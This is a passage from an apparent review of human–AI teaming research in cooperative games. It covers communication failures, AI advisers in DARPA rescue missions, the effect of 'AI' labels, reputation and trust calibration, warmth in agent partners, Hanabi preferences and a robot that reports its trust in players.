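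In the game's hardest setting, the researchers also took away the agents' messages altogether. The best team's score on coordination tasks fell from 17.5% to 5.3% of the maximum, while its score on other tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. All the players were copies of the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these figures don't measure how much a team with a person would lose without messages.

A sender can tell from a confirmation whether to try again. The robots in Gervits and colleagues' study repeated each instruction they accepted, for instance by announcing that they were moving to area Alpha. If a robot named the wrong area, the person could correct it before it got there. In a later DARPA study, in which teams disposed of bombs, players could answer an artificial adviser by choosing from a set of replies.

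### Markers with two meanings

Few game studies cause a communication failure on purpose, so it is usually hard to separate the failure from whatever else went wrong. In the second study in DARPA's programme, however, the researchers gave teammates conflicting information without telling them (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*).

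Sixty-four teams of three people each played two 15-minute missions in a collapsed office building. Players could leave numbered markers near rooms to tell teammates what was inside. Each player saw an on-screen explanation of the numbers, but one player in every team saw a different one.

| Marker | Meaning for two players | Meaning for the third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no victim | regular victim |
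| 2 | regular victim | no victim |
| 3 | critical victim | critical victim |

If one of the two players with the usual meanings found a regular victim and left marker 2, the third player would think the room was empty and might walk past. If one of those two players left marker 1 at an empty room, the third might waste time searching it. The players also had different maps, each showing victims and rubble in one part of the building that everyone could see and in another part that only that player could see.

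Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, built an agent called ToMCAT to work out which player had the different meanings. It observed which victims appeared on each player's screen and which markers the player then placed. It learned from recorded missions how probable each marker was under each set of meanings, and it updated its estimate during play.

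Suppose that players choose the marker that matches their own screen 80% of the time. At first, each of the three players is equally likely to be the odd one out. If the player in green sees a regular victim and places marker 1, the probability that green is the odd one out rises from 1/3 to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67

A second marker of the same kind raises it to 0.89. The 80% is invented, and the real calculation is more complicated because players also talk. If they notice the conflict and agree on one meaning, green will start using the same markers as everyone else, so ToMCAT also estimates which meaning the team has adopted. Soares and colleagues used only each team's first mission, because if a team had agreed on a meaning before its second, it might be impossible to tell who had started with the different one.

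ToMCAT identified the right player in 65% of 52 missions, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 other missions, it was right in about five (41%), while human observers did no better than guessing. Guessing would get at least five of 12 right more than a third of the time, so this smaller test is weak evidence.

Most of ToMCAT's mistakes came from missions in which players hardly used the markers or gave them a meaning of their own. One player used marker 2 for rooms with rubble to clear. Because there were no victims nearby, ToMCAT wrongly inferred that the player had the different set of marker meanings. It also assumed that players noticed every victim on their screens, and it didn't use their conversations, where they might have explained what they meant.

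Freeman and colleagues compared six agents with human observers on 24 missions that the developers hadn't used for training. The agents had to infer the marker meanings and which map each player had, predict the team's final score, and predict whether a player would enter a room that a teammate with different meanings had marked. They did better than guessing in nearly all cases, but human observers were more accurate on all four tasks. The agents got better at identifying the marker meanings as a mission went on, but they didn't reliably improve at identifying the maps, perhaps because players often ignored the maps and so gave few clues.

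The study tested whether an agent could detect a misunderstanding, not whether it could correct one. Every team had conflicting markers, so the study can't show how much the misunderstanding lowered scores. The loss may have been modest, because everyone had the same marker for critical victims, who were worth 50 points each, while regular victims were worth 10.

### Whether the advisers raised scores

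The programme's third study let artificial advisers intervene. Six research groups each built one, while some teams played with a human adviser or none. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, counted 2,067 messages from the artificial advisers over 232 missions, or about nine per mission.

There is little evidence that advice raised scores. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions through Decision-Theoretic Reasoning* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reports that teams with a human adviser did not perform significantly better than teams without one. The 13 teams with the researchers' own artificial adviser had the lowest scores. These teams had generally shown less skill at the game before the missions, and their adviser sent the fewest messages. It modelled general qualities of teamwork,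 such as coordination and motivation, but not the rescue task itself. However, its teams had the best result for collective effort, ahead of those with a human adviser.

This adviser messaged players who had left at least two of a teammate's requests unanswered. These lapses became less frequent after the message in 12 of 18 missions. If the message had no effect and lapses were equally likely to rise or fall, there would be about a 12% chance of a drop in at least 12 missions. Another message asked the whole team to help someone with at least five open requests, and the problem became less frequent in only two of 20 missions. The adviser sometimes mistook markers for requests, so some of the problems it responded to may not have existed.

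*TRIBE* tested whether advisers affected how teams talked. The researchers sorted 222 missions into eight groups by the topics of the players' conversations, then ranked the groups by average score, which ranged from 421 to 635. Of the 28 missions without an adviser, 16 fell into the three highest-scoring groups, compared with 9 to 15 missions for each kind of adviser.

*TRIBE* attributes this difference to chance in how the programme assigned teams, with stronger teams happening to have no adviser. The skill tests before the missions support this explanation for Pynadath and colleagues' teams. But *TRIBE* grouped teams by their conversations during the missions, when the advisers were already sending messages. If bad advice had made those conversations worse, the advised teams would also have been placed in lower groups.

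Conversations in teams with artificial advisers did change over time in significantly different ways from those in teams without one, but *TRIBE* found no significant difference for human advisers. Pynadath and colleagues' adviser had the best result on this measure. After its 80 messages, conversations moved to a higher-ranked group 26 times (32.5%) and to a lower-ranked one 16 times (20%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its teams also had more room to improve, since many were in the lower groups.

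*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) found that teams scored higher in their second missions when more of the adviser's messages shared information (a correlation of 0.32) or reported progress (0.25), and lower when more of them were encouragement (−0.24). Encouragement made up 30% of all messages. In one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes.

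In *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) found that scores were lower when advisers sent more messages about what a player seemed to think or need (correlation −0.29). An example is "Blue, it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim." The player may already know this, in which case reading the message only takes up time. But the *share* of messages that were of this kind hardly correlated with the score (−0.08).

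These correlations don't show that any kind of message raised or lowered scores, because an adviser that responds to problems will send more messages to teams that are already struggling. The same applies to Bendell and colleagues' finding that teams with one of the advisers placed fewer markers when more of its messages were about markers. The reminders may have annoyed the players, or the adviser may have sent them because the players weren't using markers. An experiment could test this by having the adviser randomly withhold some of the messages it was about to send.

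### Repairing a misunderstanding

The simplest way to repair a misunderstanding is to ask a question. On another of Pynadath and colleagues' teams, the adviser again suggested helping the player in red, and a teammate asked what red needed. Red gave a victim's type and location, and the teammate went to treat the victim. On a third team, the same question led red to admit forgetting to pick up an old marker that could have misled someone later. The adviser had misread that marker as a request, but its mistake still led to a useful conversation.

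By the earlier estimate, stopping for 10 steps to ask "Are you making the beef?" loses about 1.8 points, whereas making a duplicate burger loses 35. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a duplicate by more than about 5 percentage points, not counting any time the agent loses in replying. Confirming every message would waste time when the risk of a duplicate is already below about 5%, for instance because the person has started chopping lettuce.

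A player who misses the agent's message can also watch what its cook does. If she sees it carrying raw beef, she can tell which of the two orders it is making. If she has fetched only bread so far, she can switch to the lettuce burger without losing anything. Watching is less useful in the rescue missions, where teammates are often in different rooms. The experiments on inferring intentions didn't test how well a team recovers after a message has failed.

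Planning before play can make some messages unnecessary, for instance if two cooks agree that whoever is nearer the pan always takes the beef order. In DARPA's second study, half of the teams had three minutes to plan before their second mission, and the other half did maths problems. This was a good way to test planning, but Freeman and colleagues' evaluation covers how accurately the agents and observers judged the teams, not whether planning raised scores. In the third study, every team had two minutes to plan, so there were no teams without planning time to compare them with.

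### Robots that share one memory

Gervits and colleagues tested a way to prevent misunderstandings between artificial teammates. In their simulated spacecraft, a person marked rocks and radiation zones on a map while fuel tubes in three wings of the ship kept breaking. The person had to switch off each broken tube before one of two robots could repair it. The robots followed the same rules in every game and couldn't send each other messages. For half of the participants, the robots shared one store of knowledge about the task, so each could immediately use anything the other learned. For the rest, each robot had its own store.

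The researchers analysed results from 26 people, 13 in each group. Each team's score was the time it kept going multiplied by the person's accuracy on the map.

| Measure | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.60 | 9.51 |
| Map accuracy | 63% | 81% |
| Tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Correctly formed instructions | 50% | 50% |

The differences in score, accuracy and repairs were significant. People were no better at giving instructions when the robots shared their knowledge, so clearer speech can't explain the improvement. Robots with separate knowledge often went to the same wing, or spent about 30 seconds travelling to a wing where the other robot had just finished the repairs. People could have prevented this by telling each robot what the other was doing, but they generally didn't. Sharing knowledge made those messages unnecessary. It did not significantly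 reduce people's reported workload, perhaps because they spent the saved time on the map.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers excluded ten of the 36 people they recruited, eight of them because their results suggested they hadn't followed the instructions. If poor results were more common in one group, excluding them could have biased the comparison.

A game with several artificial teammates could use the same method, but a person can't access the robots' memory. In the burger kitchen, the closest equivalent would be an on-screen order list showing which cook had claimed each burger. The person would still have to look at the list, and the agent would have to make the burger it had claimed.

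## What players think of an artificial teammate

In a cooking game, a player who doubts her artificial teammate may disregard its claims on orders and fetch the lettuce herself instead of asking for it. Her opinion of the teammate can depend on whether she believes it is an AI, the skill she sees in it, and how it behaves toward her, such as whether it makes way for her or grabs the ingredient she was about to pick up. These influences are mixed together in ordinary play. If the teammate ignores her warning and burns the beef, she may dislike it because they lost the burger, because it ignored her, or because she never expected much of an AI. To separate these influences, an experimenter has to vary one and keep the others the same.

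### The label "AI"

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of the artificial agent. Rosero and colleagues planned one with the real-time game *Overcooked 2*. The same hidden person would play with every participant, but half the participants would believe their teammate was a person and half that it was an AI. Any difference between the two groups' opinions of the teammate should then come from that belief rather than from how the teammate played. Rosero and colleagues cite Musick and colleagues (2021) for this reasoning.

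Participants would speak their orders aloud, and the hidden person would answer only with the game's emoticons. Each participant would play three levels with a low task load and three with a high one, and rate the team after every level. The researchers wanted about 102 people who had finished the game's story mode, since experienced players can give short, usable orders. They had four hypotheses:

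- Teams score less when players experience a higher workload.
- Players who think well of their teammate communicate better with it, whether they believe it is a person or an AI.
- A higher task load lowers communication quality in both groups, but more in the "AI" group, because of how players see the teammate.
- A higher task load lowers performance in both groups, and the "AI" group performs worse, again because of how players see the teammate.

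The 2021 paper reports only this plan, and Rosero and colleagues don't appear to have published results since. A study of 102 people split into two equal groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the predicted direction.

The design has a weak point because the hidden person decides which orders to carry out. Communication quality depends on those decisions, so a hidden person who knows which label the participant saw could unintentionally change the result. Hiding the label from this person would prevent that, but Rosero and colleagues don't mention doing so.

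The emoticons stop a voice from giving the secret away, but they also make the supposedly human teammate behave oddly, since most people with a microphone would talk. Participants would say at the end whether they believed they had played with an AI. Excluding the doubters would create another problem, because the people who noticed how human the cooking looked may also have liked it most.

According to Rosero and colleagues, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) found little difference in performance between teams in a word-guessing game, but people rated partners they believed to be AI as less intelligent and less likeable. The game isn't real-time, so players had time to think about their partner's clues. The AI label apparently still affected their opinions after they had seen the partner play.

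Rosero and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Walliser and colleagues, in which people communicated less with autonomous teammates than with human ones. When the researchers presented the agent as a teammate instead of a tool, people communicated with it significantly more and the teams performed better. This comparison is more useful to game developers than the one between "human" and "AI", because they can't honestly tell players that an agent is a person but can choose whether to introduce it as a squadmate or as equipment.

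A teammate's label may affect the result more when players can choose how much to communicate. A player who dislikes her partner in a cooking game can stop giving orders and do everything herself, but in a word game she still has to exchange clues with her partner.

Labels can also affect how generously people behave. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with economic games, none in real time, and found that people were less inclined to cooperate with an AI than with another person. One player in these games can gain at the other's expense, but both cooks in the burger kitchen get the same points, so a player has no reason to cheat the agent. She might still be less willing to step aside for it.

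### Reputation and observed skill

A player may hear that an agent is good or bad before playing with it. In *Performance rather than Reputation Affects Humans' Trust towards an Artificial Agent*, Becker, Spannagl and colleagues (2025) tested how long such a reputation lasts. Their 253 participants played a cooperative puzzle game similar to *Tetris*, without time pressure. On each turn, a participant could choose one of four pieces and place it, or let the agent choose.

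Participants read a text that gave the agent a high or low reputation, then played with an agent whose actual skill was high or low. The researchers asked about trust after the reading and again after the game, and recorded how often participants let the agent choose during the game.

The agent's reputation affected trust before the game, but not once play began. From then on, the agent's performance affected both how often people delegated to it and how much they said they trusted it. Trust changed most in people whose agent performed much better or worse than its reputation suggested.

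Reputation should matter somewhat less over time to a player who weighs evidence sensibly. Suppose she treats a good reputation like having seen four good moves out of five, and a bad one like having seen one out of five. She would expect 80% good moves in the first case and 20% in the second. If she then watches 20 moves, of which 10 are good, her estimate becomes 14/25, or 56%, after the good reputation and 11/25, or 44%, after the bad one. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 12. In the experiment the gap closed much faster, so participants seem to have given the text very little weight once they could watch the agent.

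Participants in Becker and colleagues' study could easily watch the agent, though, because a badly chosen piece was visible at once and they could look at it for as long as they liked. In a real-time cooking game, a player may be chopping lettuce when the agent makes a mistake, and it may be unclear who was at fault when an order expires, so an agent's reputation could last longer. Becker and colleagues limit their conclusion to new tools that people can explore.

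The result also doesn't show that the effect of the label "AI" fades. Players could check the text's claim about skill within a few moves, but the label may lead them to expect coldness or a lack of understanding, which good moves don't refute.

Becker's conference abstract, *An agent's reputation and skill affect self-reported trust differently from behavioral trust*, appears to describe the same experiment. It adds that the effect of the agent's skill on trust after the game depended on how well the participant played. It makes sense for people to judge an agent partly against themselves, because an agent that chooses good pieces 60% of the time helps someone who does so 40% of the time but hinders someone who does so 80% of the time.

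### When trust matches ability

In a review of trust in AI, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. In the burger kitchen, these might be how reliably the agent takes the beef out of the pan, how willing the player is to depend on it, and whether she walks away from the pan. Each can change without the others. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the reputation text changed trust even though the agent stayed the same.

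In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) distinguish trust calibration from trust resolution, which is whether a person trusts an agent in the right range of situations. A player can have the right overall level of trust in an agent and still trust it at the wrong moments.

In an invented example, leaving the pan lets the player do other work worth 4 points. If the beef burns and the order expires, the team is 30 points worse off. When the agent rescues the beef with probability s, the average result of leaving it is

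4 − (1 − s) × 30

This is positive only if s is above about 87%. Suppose the agent rescues the beef 95% of the time when its cook is near the pan but only 40% of the time when the cook is on the other side of the counter, and that both situations are equally common.

| What the player does | Average result per chance to leave the pan |
|---|---|
| Leaves it only when the agent is near | +1.25 |
| Never leaves it | 0 |
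| Leaves it at random, 67.5% of the time | −3.9 |
| Always leaves it | −5.75 |

The player in the third row delegates 67.5% of the time, which matches the agent's overall success rate. She would do better never to delegate, even though her trust looks perfectly calibrated. The player in the first row delegates only half of the time and is the only one who gains. To play like her, a person has to know when the agent is reliable, which they can't learn from a label or the agent's general reputation.

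The two mistakes also differ in severity. Watching the pan unnecessarily when the agent is near loses 2.5 points on average, while leaving it when the agent is far away loses 14. In a game where the agent's failures did little harm, too little trust could easily be the worse mistake.

### Warmth and the choice to play again

Psychologists have found that people quickly judge a stranger's warmth (whether the stranger means well) and competence (whether the stranger can act on those intentions). *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested whether the same judgements predict which artificial partners people prefer, in three studies with 501 people in total.

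The game, Coins, runs in real time, with 300 time steps in a one-minute round. Two players of different colours move around a small room and collect coins in either colour. Under the original rules, every coin gives 1 point to the player who picks it up, but taking a coin in the other player's colour also costs that player 2 points. If both players grab everything and the colours are equally common, their combined score averages zero, because half of the coins add 1 point and half subtract 1. They do best together when each collects only their own colour, but either can always gain points by taking the other's coins too.

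McKee and colleagues trained selfish agents, which were rewarded only for their own points, and prosocial agents, which were also rewarded for their partner's. They made a steady and an unsteady version of each, and often replaced the unsteady agents' chosen moves with random ones. As intended, people rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the unsteady ones.

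In the first study, 101 people played 12 rounds, rated their partner after each one and compared partners after every second round. They preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones. They also tended to prefer partners they had scored more with, but their ratings of warmth and competence predicted their preferences better than the scores did. The second study changed the rules so that nobody could lose points, and its 99 participants showed the same pattern.

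Stating a preference has no consequences for a participant, so the third study gave people a real choice. Each of 301 people played one round with one agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play another round with it or alone. They earned money for their points. The score alone predicted this choice with a fit of 0.10, where 1 would be perfect, and the ratings predicted it with a fit of 0.24. Each additional unit of rated warmth multiplied the odds of playing with the agent again by about 2.1, which would raise an even chance to 68%.

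Warmth ratings may partly reflect how much people like the agent, so it would be unsurprising that they predict whether people stay with it. The researchers varied how prosocial the agents were, so the experiments show that prosociality changed people's preferences. They are weaker evidence that the *impression* of warmth caused the change.

Unexpectedly, people in the first two studies liked a partner less the more competent it seemed, after allowing for warmth. In the third, competence made no significant difference to their choice. People also preferred the unsteady selfish agent to the steady one. This may be because a selfish partner in Coins takes more of the player's coins when it moves efficiently. In the burger kitchen, where both cooks share every point, a competent partner can't hurt the player in this way, so the finding about competence probably doesn't apply to purely cooperative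 games. The finding about warmth might, because an agent in those games can still block a corridor or take the plate the player was walking towards.

Some players reacted strongly to their partners in their written comments. One wanted to download the program's code and erase a selfish agent. Others felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial agents, which seems to conflict with Karpus and colleagues' account of people readily exploiting a kind machine. But these players had watched their partner hold back for a whole minute, and a few admitted taking its coins anyway, so people can feel bad about exploiting an agent and still do it.

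### Hanabi players who preferred the other agent

In a purely cooperative game, players' preferences can also differ from what the scores would suggest. Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi, a turn-based card game, with each of two agents. SmartBot follows rules that its programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game by trial and error, with a method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The participants didn't know which agent was which.

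The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it and thought it the better player. Mental workload was the only comparison that favoured neither agent.

The study had so few players that it could have missed a real difference in scores. However, lower scores with Other-Play can't explain why the people who did best with it preferred SmartBot. One player scored 70 out of a possible 75 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still chose SmartBot as firmly as the scale allowed. The three players who scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with Other-Play made the same choice.

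Perhaps these players didn't credit the agent with the result. A Hanabi score depends on the order of the cards as well as on both players, and people's ratings of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with the score. But a player can see when the agent discards a card she has just given it a hint about. One participant complained about this and no longer saw any point in playing with the agent.

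The Other-Play agent was trained to play with partners trained the same way, which human players are not. Some versions also had a private code, like those that develop in self-play, in which a colour hint meant the partner should discard her fifth card.

The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 less experienced players, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge less useful. Beginners have fewer expectations for the agent to violate. If this explanation is right, testing a teammate only on beginners could miss a problem that experienced players would notice at once.

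Comments suggest that some players rated their workload with Other-Play as low because they had given up on cooperating with it. A low rating can therefore mean that the partner made the game easier or that the player stopped trying to work with it, and researchers have to look at the player's behaviour to tell which.

The follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 players. The researchers first measured properties of the agents that can be assessed without a human partner, then checked which of these properties correlated with people's preferences. Three measures predicted preferences better than the team's final score did: how varied the agent's actions were, how strategically dominant it was, and how well it teamed with other artificial agents. The 2021 study had tested only one learned agent, Other-Play, so its result may be specific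 to that agent rather than true of learned agents in general.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) introduces a questionnaire that measures cooperation more directly, with scales for how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team. It draws on three studies with 409 people, including 94 who played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. These partners play differently, so a higher rating for the person could come from how that person played and not only from being labelled human.

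### An agent that reports its trust in the player

An artificial teammate can also trust the player more or less. An agent that doesn't expect the player to clear a blocked doorway may do it alone, and the player may wonder why it didn't wait. *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the agent explains itself. At Delft University of Technology, 120 people each played a ten-minute, real-time rescue mission with a robot teammate on a simple grid seen from above.

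The team had to find six victims and carry them to safety. Only the robot could remove trees, either teammate could handle stones, and rocks and critically injured victims required both. The player sent messages by pressing buttons, for example to announce that she would search an area.

The robot kept separate estimates for three tasks: searching, removing obstacles and rescuing victims. For each task, its trust was the sum of two beliefs:

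trust = belief that she can do it + belief that she will do it

Both beliefs started at 0, and each relevant action raised or lowered them by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, within limits of −1 and 1. The robot also adjusted the second belief for the player's likely preference for easy tasks, and it acted on its trust only after it had seen enough consistent behaviour.

If a player reported a critically injured victim and the robot found nobody there, it lowered both beliefs by 0.4, for a total of −0.8. Leaving preferences aside, she would need four helpful actions worth 0.1 on each belief to bring the total back to 0. The robot treated the false report as a lie, although she might have pressed the wrong button. It also lowered its trust when she reported a victim without first announcing that she was searching the area, so it could come to distrust an honest player who was too busy to send a message.

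One group received only the robot's ordinary messages. The other five groups also received reports about its trust, in different forms. The table gives average ratings on a five-point scale and the robot's final estimate of the player's competence. A dash means no significant difference from the first row.

| How the robot reported its trust | Player's trust in the robot | Player's satisfaction | Estimated competence |
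|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
| Short texts with reasons, during play | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Coloured bars without reasons, during play | – | – | 0.80 |
| Charts with reasons, during play | 4.24 | 4.31 | – |
| Occasional text summaries with reasons | 4.09 | 4.51 | – |
| Occasional charts with reasons | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

All four reports with reasons raised trust and satisfaction compared with no report, while the bars alone didn't. But the group with the bars didn't differ significantly from the groups with reasons, so the study doesn't establish whether bars are any worse than reports with reasons. Different students built the five versions, which also varied in timing, layout and amount of text.

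Correcting for the five comparisons with the first group lowers the significance threshold to 0.01. The increases in trust from the two reports that gave reasons during play would still be significant, but those from the occasional summaries might not. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and most were young and had studied computer science. Such people may be more patient than others with a robot that explains its beliefs.

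The players also heard mostly good news, because they behaved well and the robot's trust stayed high in every group. A message that its trust had increased is close to a compliment. Centeio Jorge and colleagues point out that they didn't learn how people react to being distrusted. A player who reads that the robot will clear the stones alone because it doesn't trust her may try harder or stop cooperating.

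The bars seem to have changed how people played without significantly changing what they thought of the robot. The robot's estimate of players' competence rose with three of the five reports, including the bars. Players may have used the reports to learn what the robot rewarded, such as announcing a search before starting it. Such behavior makes players easier for the robot to work with, but not necessarily better at rescuing people. There were no significant differences in how much players and the robot worked together or how often players followed its suggestions.

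### How opinions change play

A player who thinks badly of an agent can communicate with it less, take over its jobs or leave the game. Each response changes what she can later learn about the agent. If she stops giving it orders, she won't see it carry any out, so a wrong first impression can last for the rest of the game.

In the earlier example, suppose she has met an agent that either rescues the beef 95% of the time or only 40%, and at first she considers both equally likely. The first time she leaves the pan, the beef burns. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she has the good agent falls to

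0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60) = 0.08

It is reasonable for her to stop leaving the pan. But one in 20 players with the good agent will have this experience, and those who never leave the pan again won't find out they were unlucky. Becker and colleagues' participants played a game without time pressure and could keep watching the agent, which may be why their opinions followed its skill so closely.

A player can test an agent with less risk by giving it a less important job, such as fetching bread. This test has limited value because trust depends on the task. An agent that always brings the bread may still fail to bring the beef, just as a player in the Delft mission could be good at searching and bad at clearing obstacles.

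It is harder to tell why players take over the agent's work. In McDonald and Gonzalez's trial, people gradually delivered more of the soups themselves, perhaps because they enjoyed it, but players who distrusted the agent would do the same. Asking players to rate the agent as they take over could separate the two explanations, as long as they answer before seeing the final score.

High trust does harm when it leads a player to rely on an agent for something it does badly. In Berberian and colleagues' second experiment with intention displays, people trusted the agent more and passed it more ingredients, but their teams scored lower. In a shooter, misplaced trust can do harm faster. A player who believes her teammate's false report that no enemies are in sight and runs into the open may be killed before she can learn to trust the teammate less.

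The Delft robot was the same program in every group, so its explanations raised trust without making it more capable. This made players' trust more accurate if they had trusted the robot too little beforehand, but less accurate if they had already trusted it enough. As with the intention displays, the study can't show which happened, because the robot's quality never varied.
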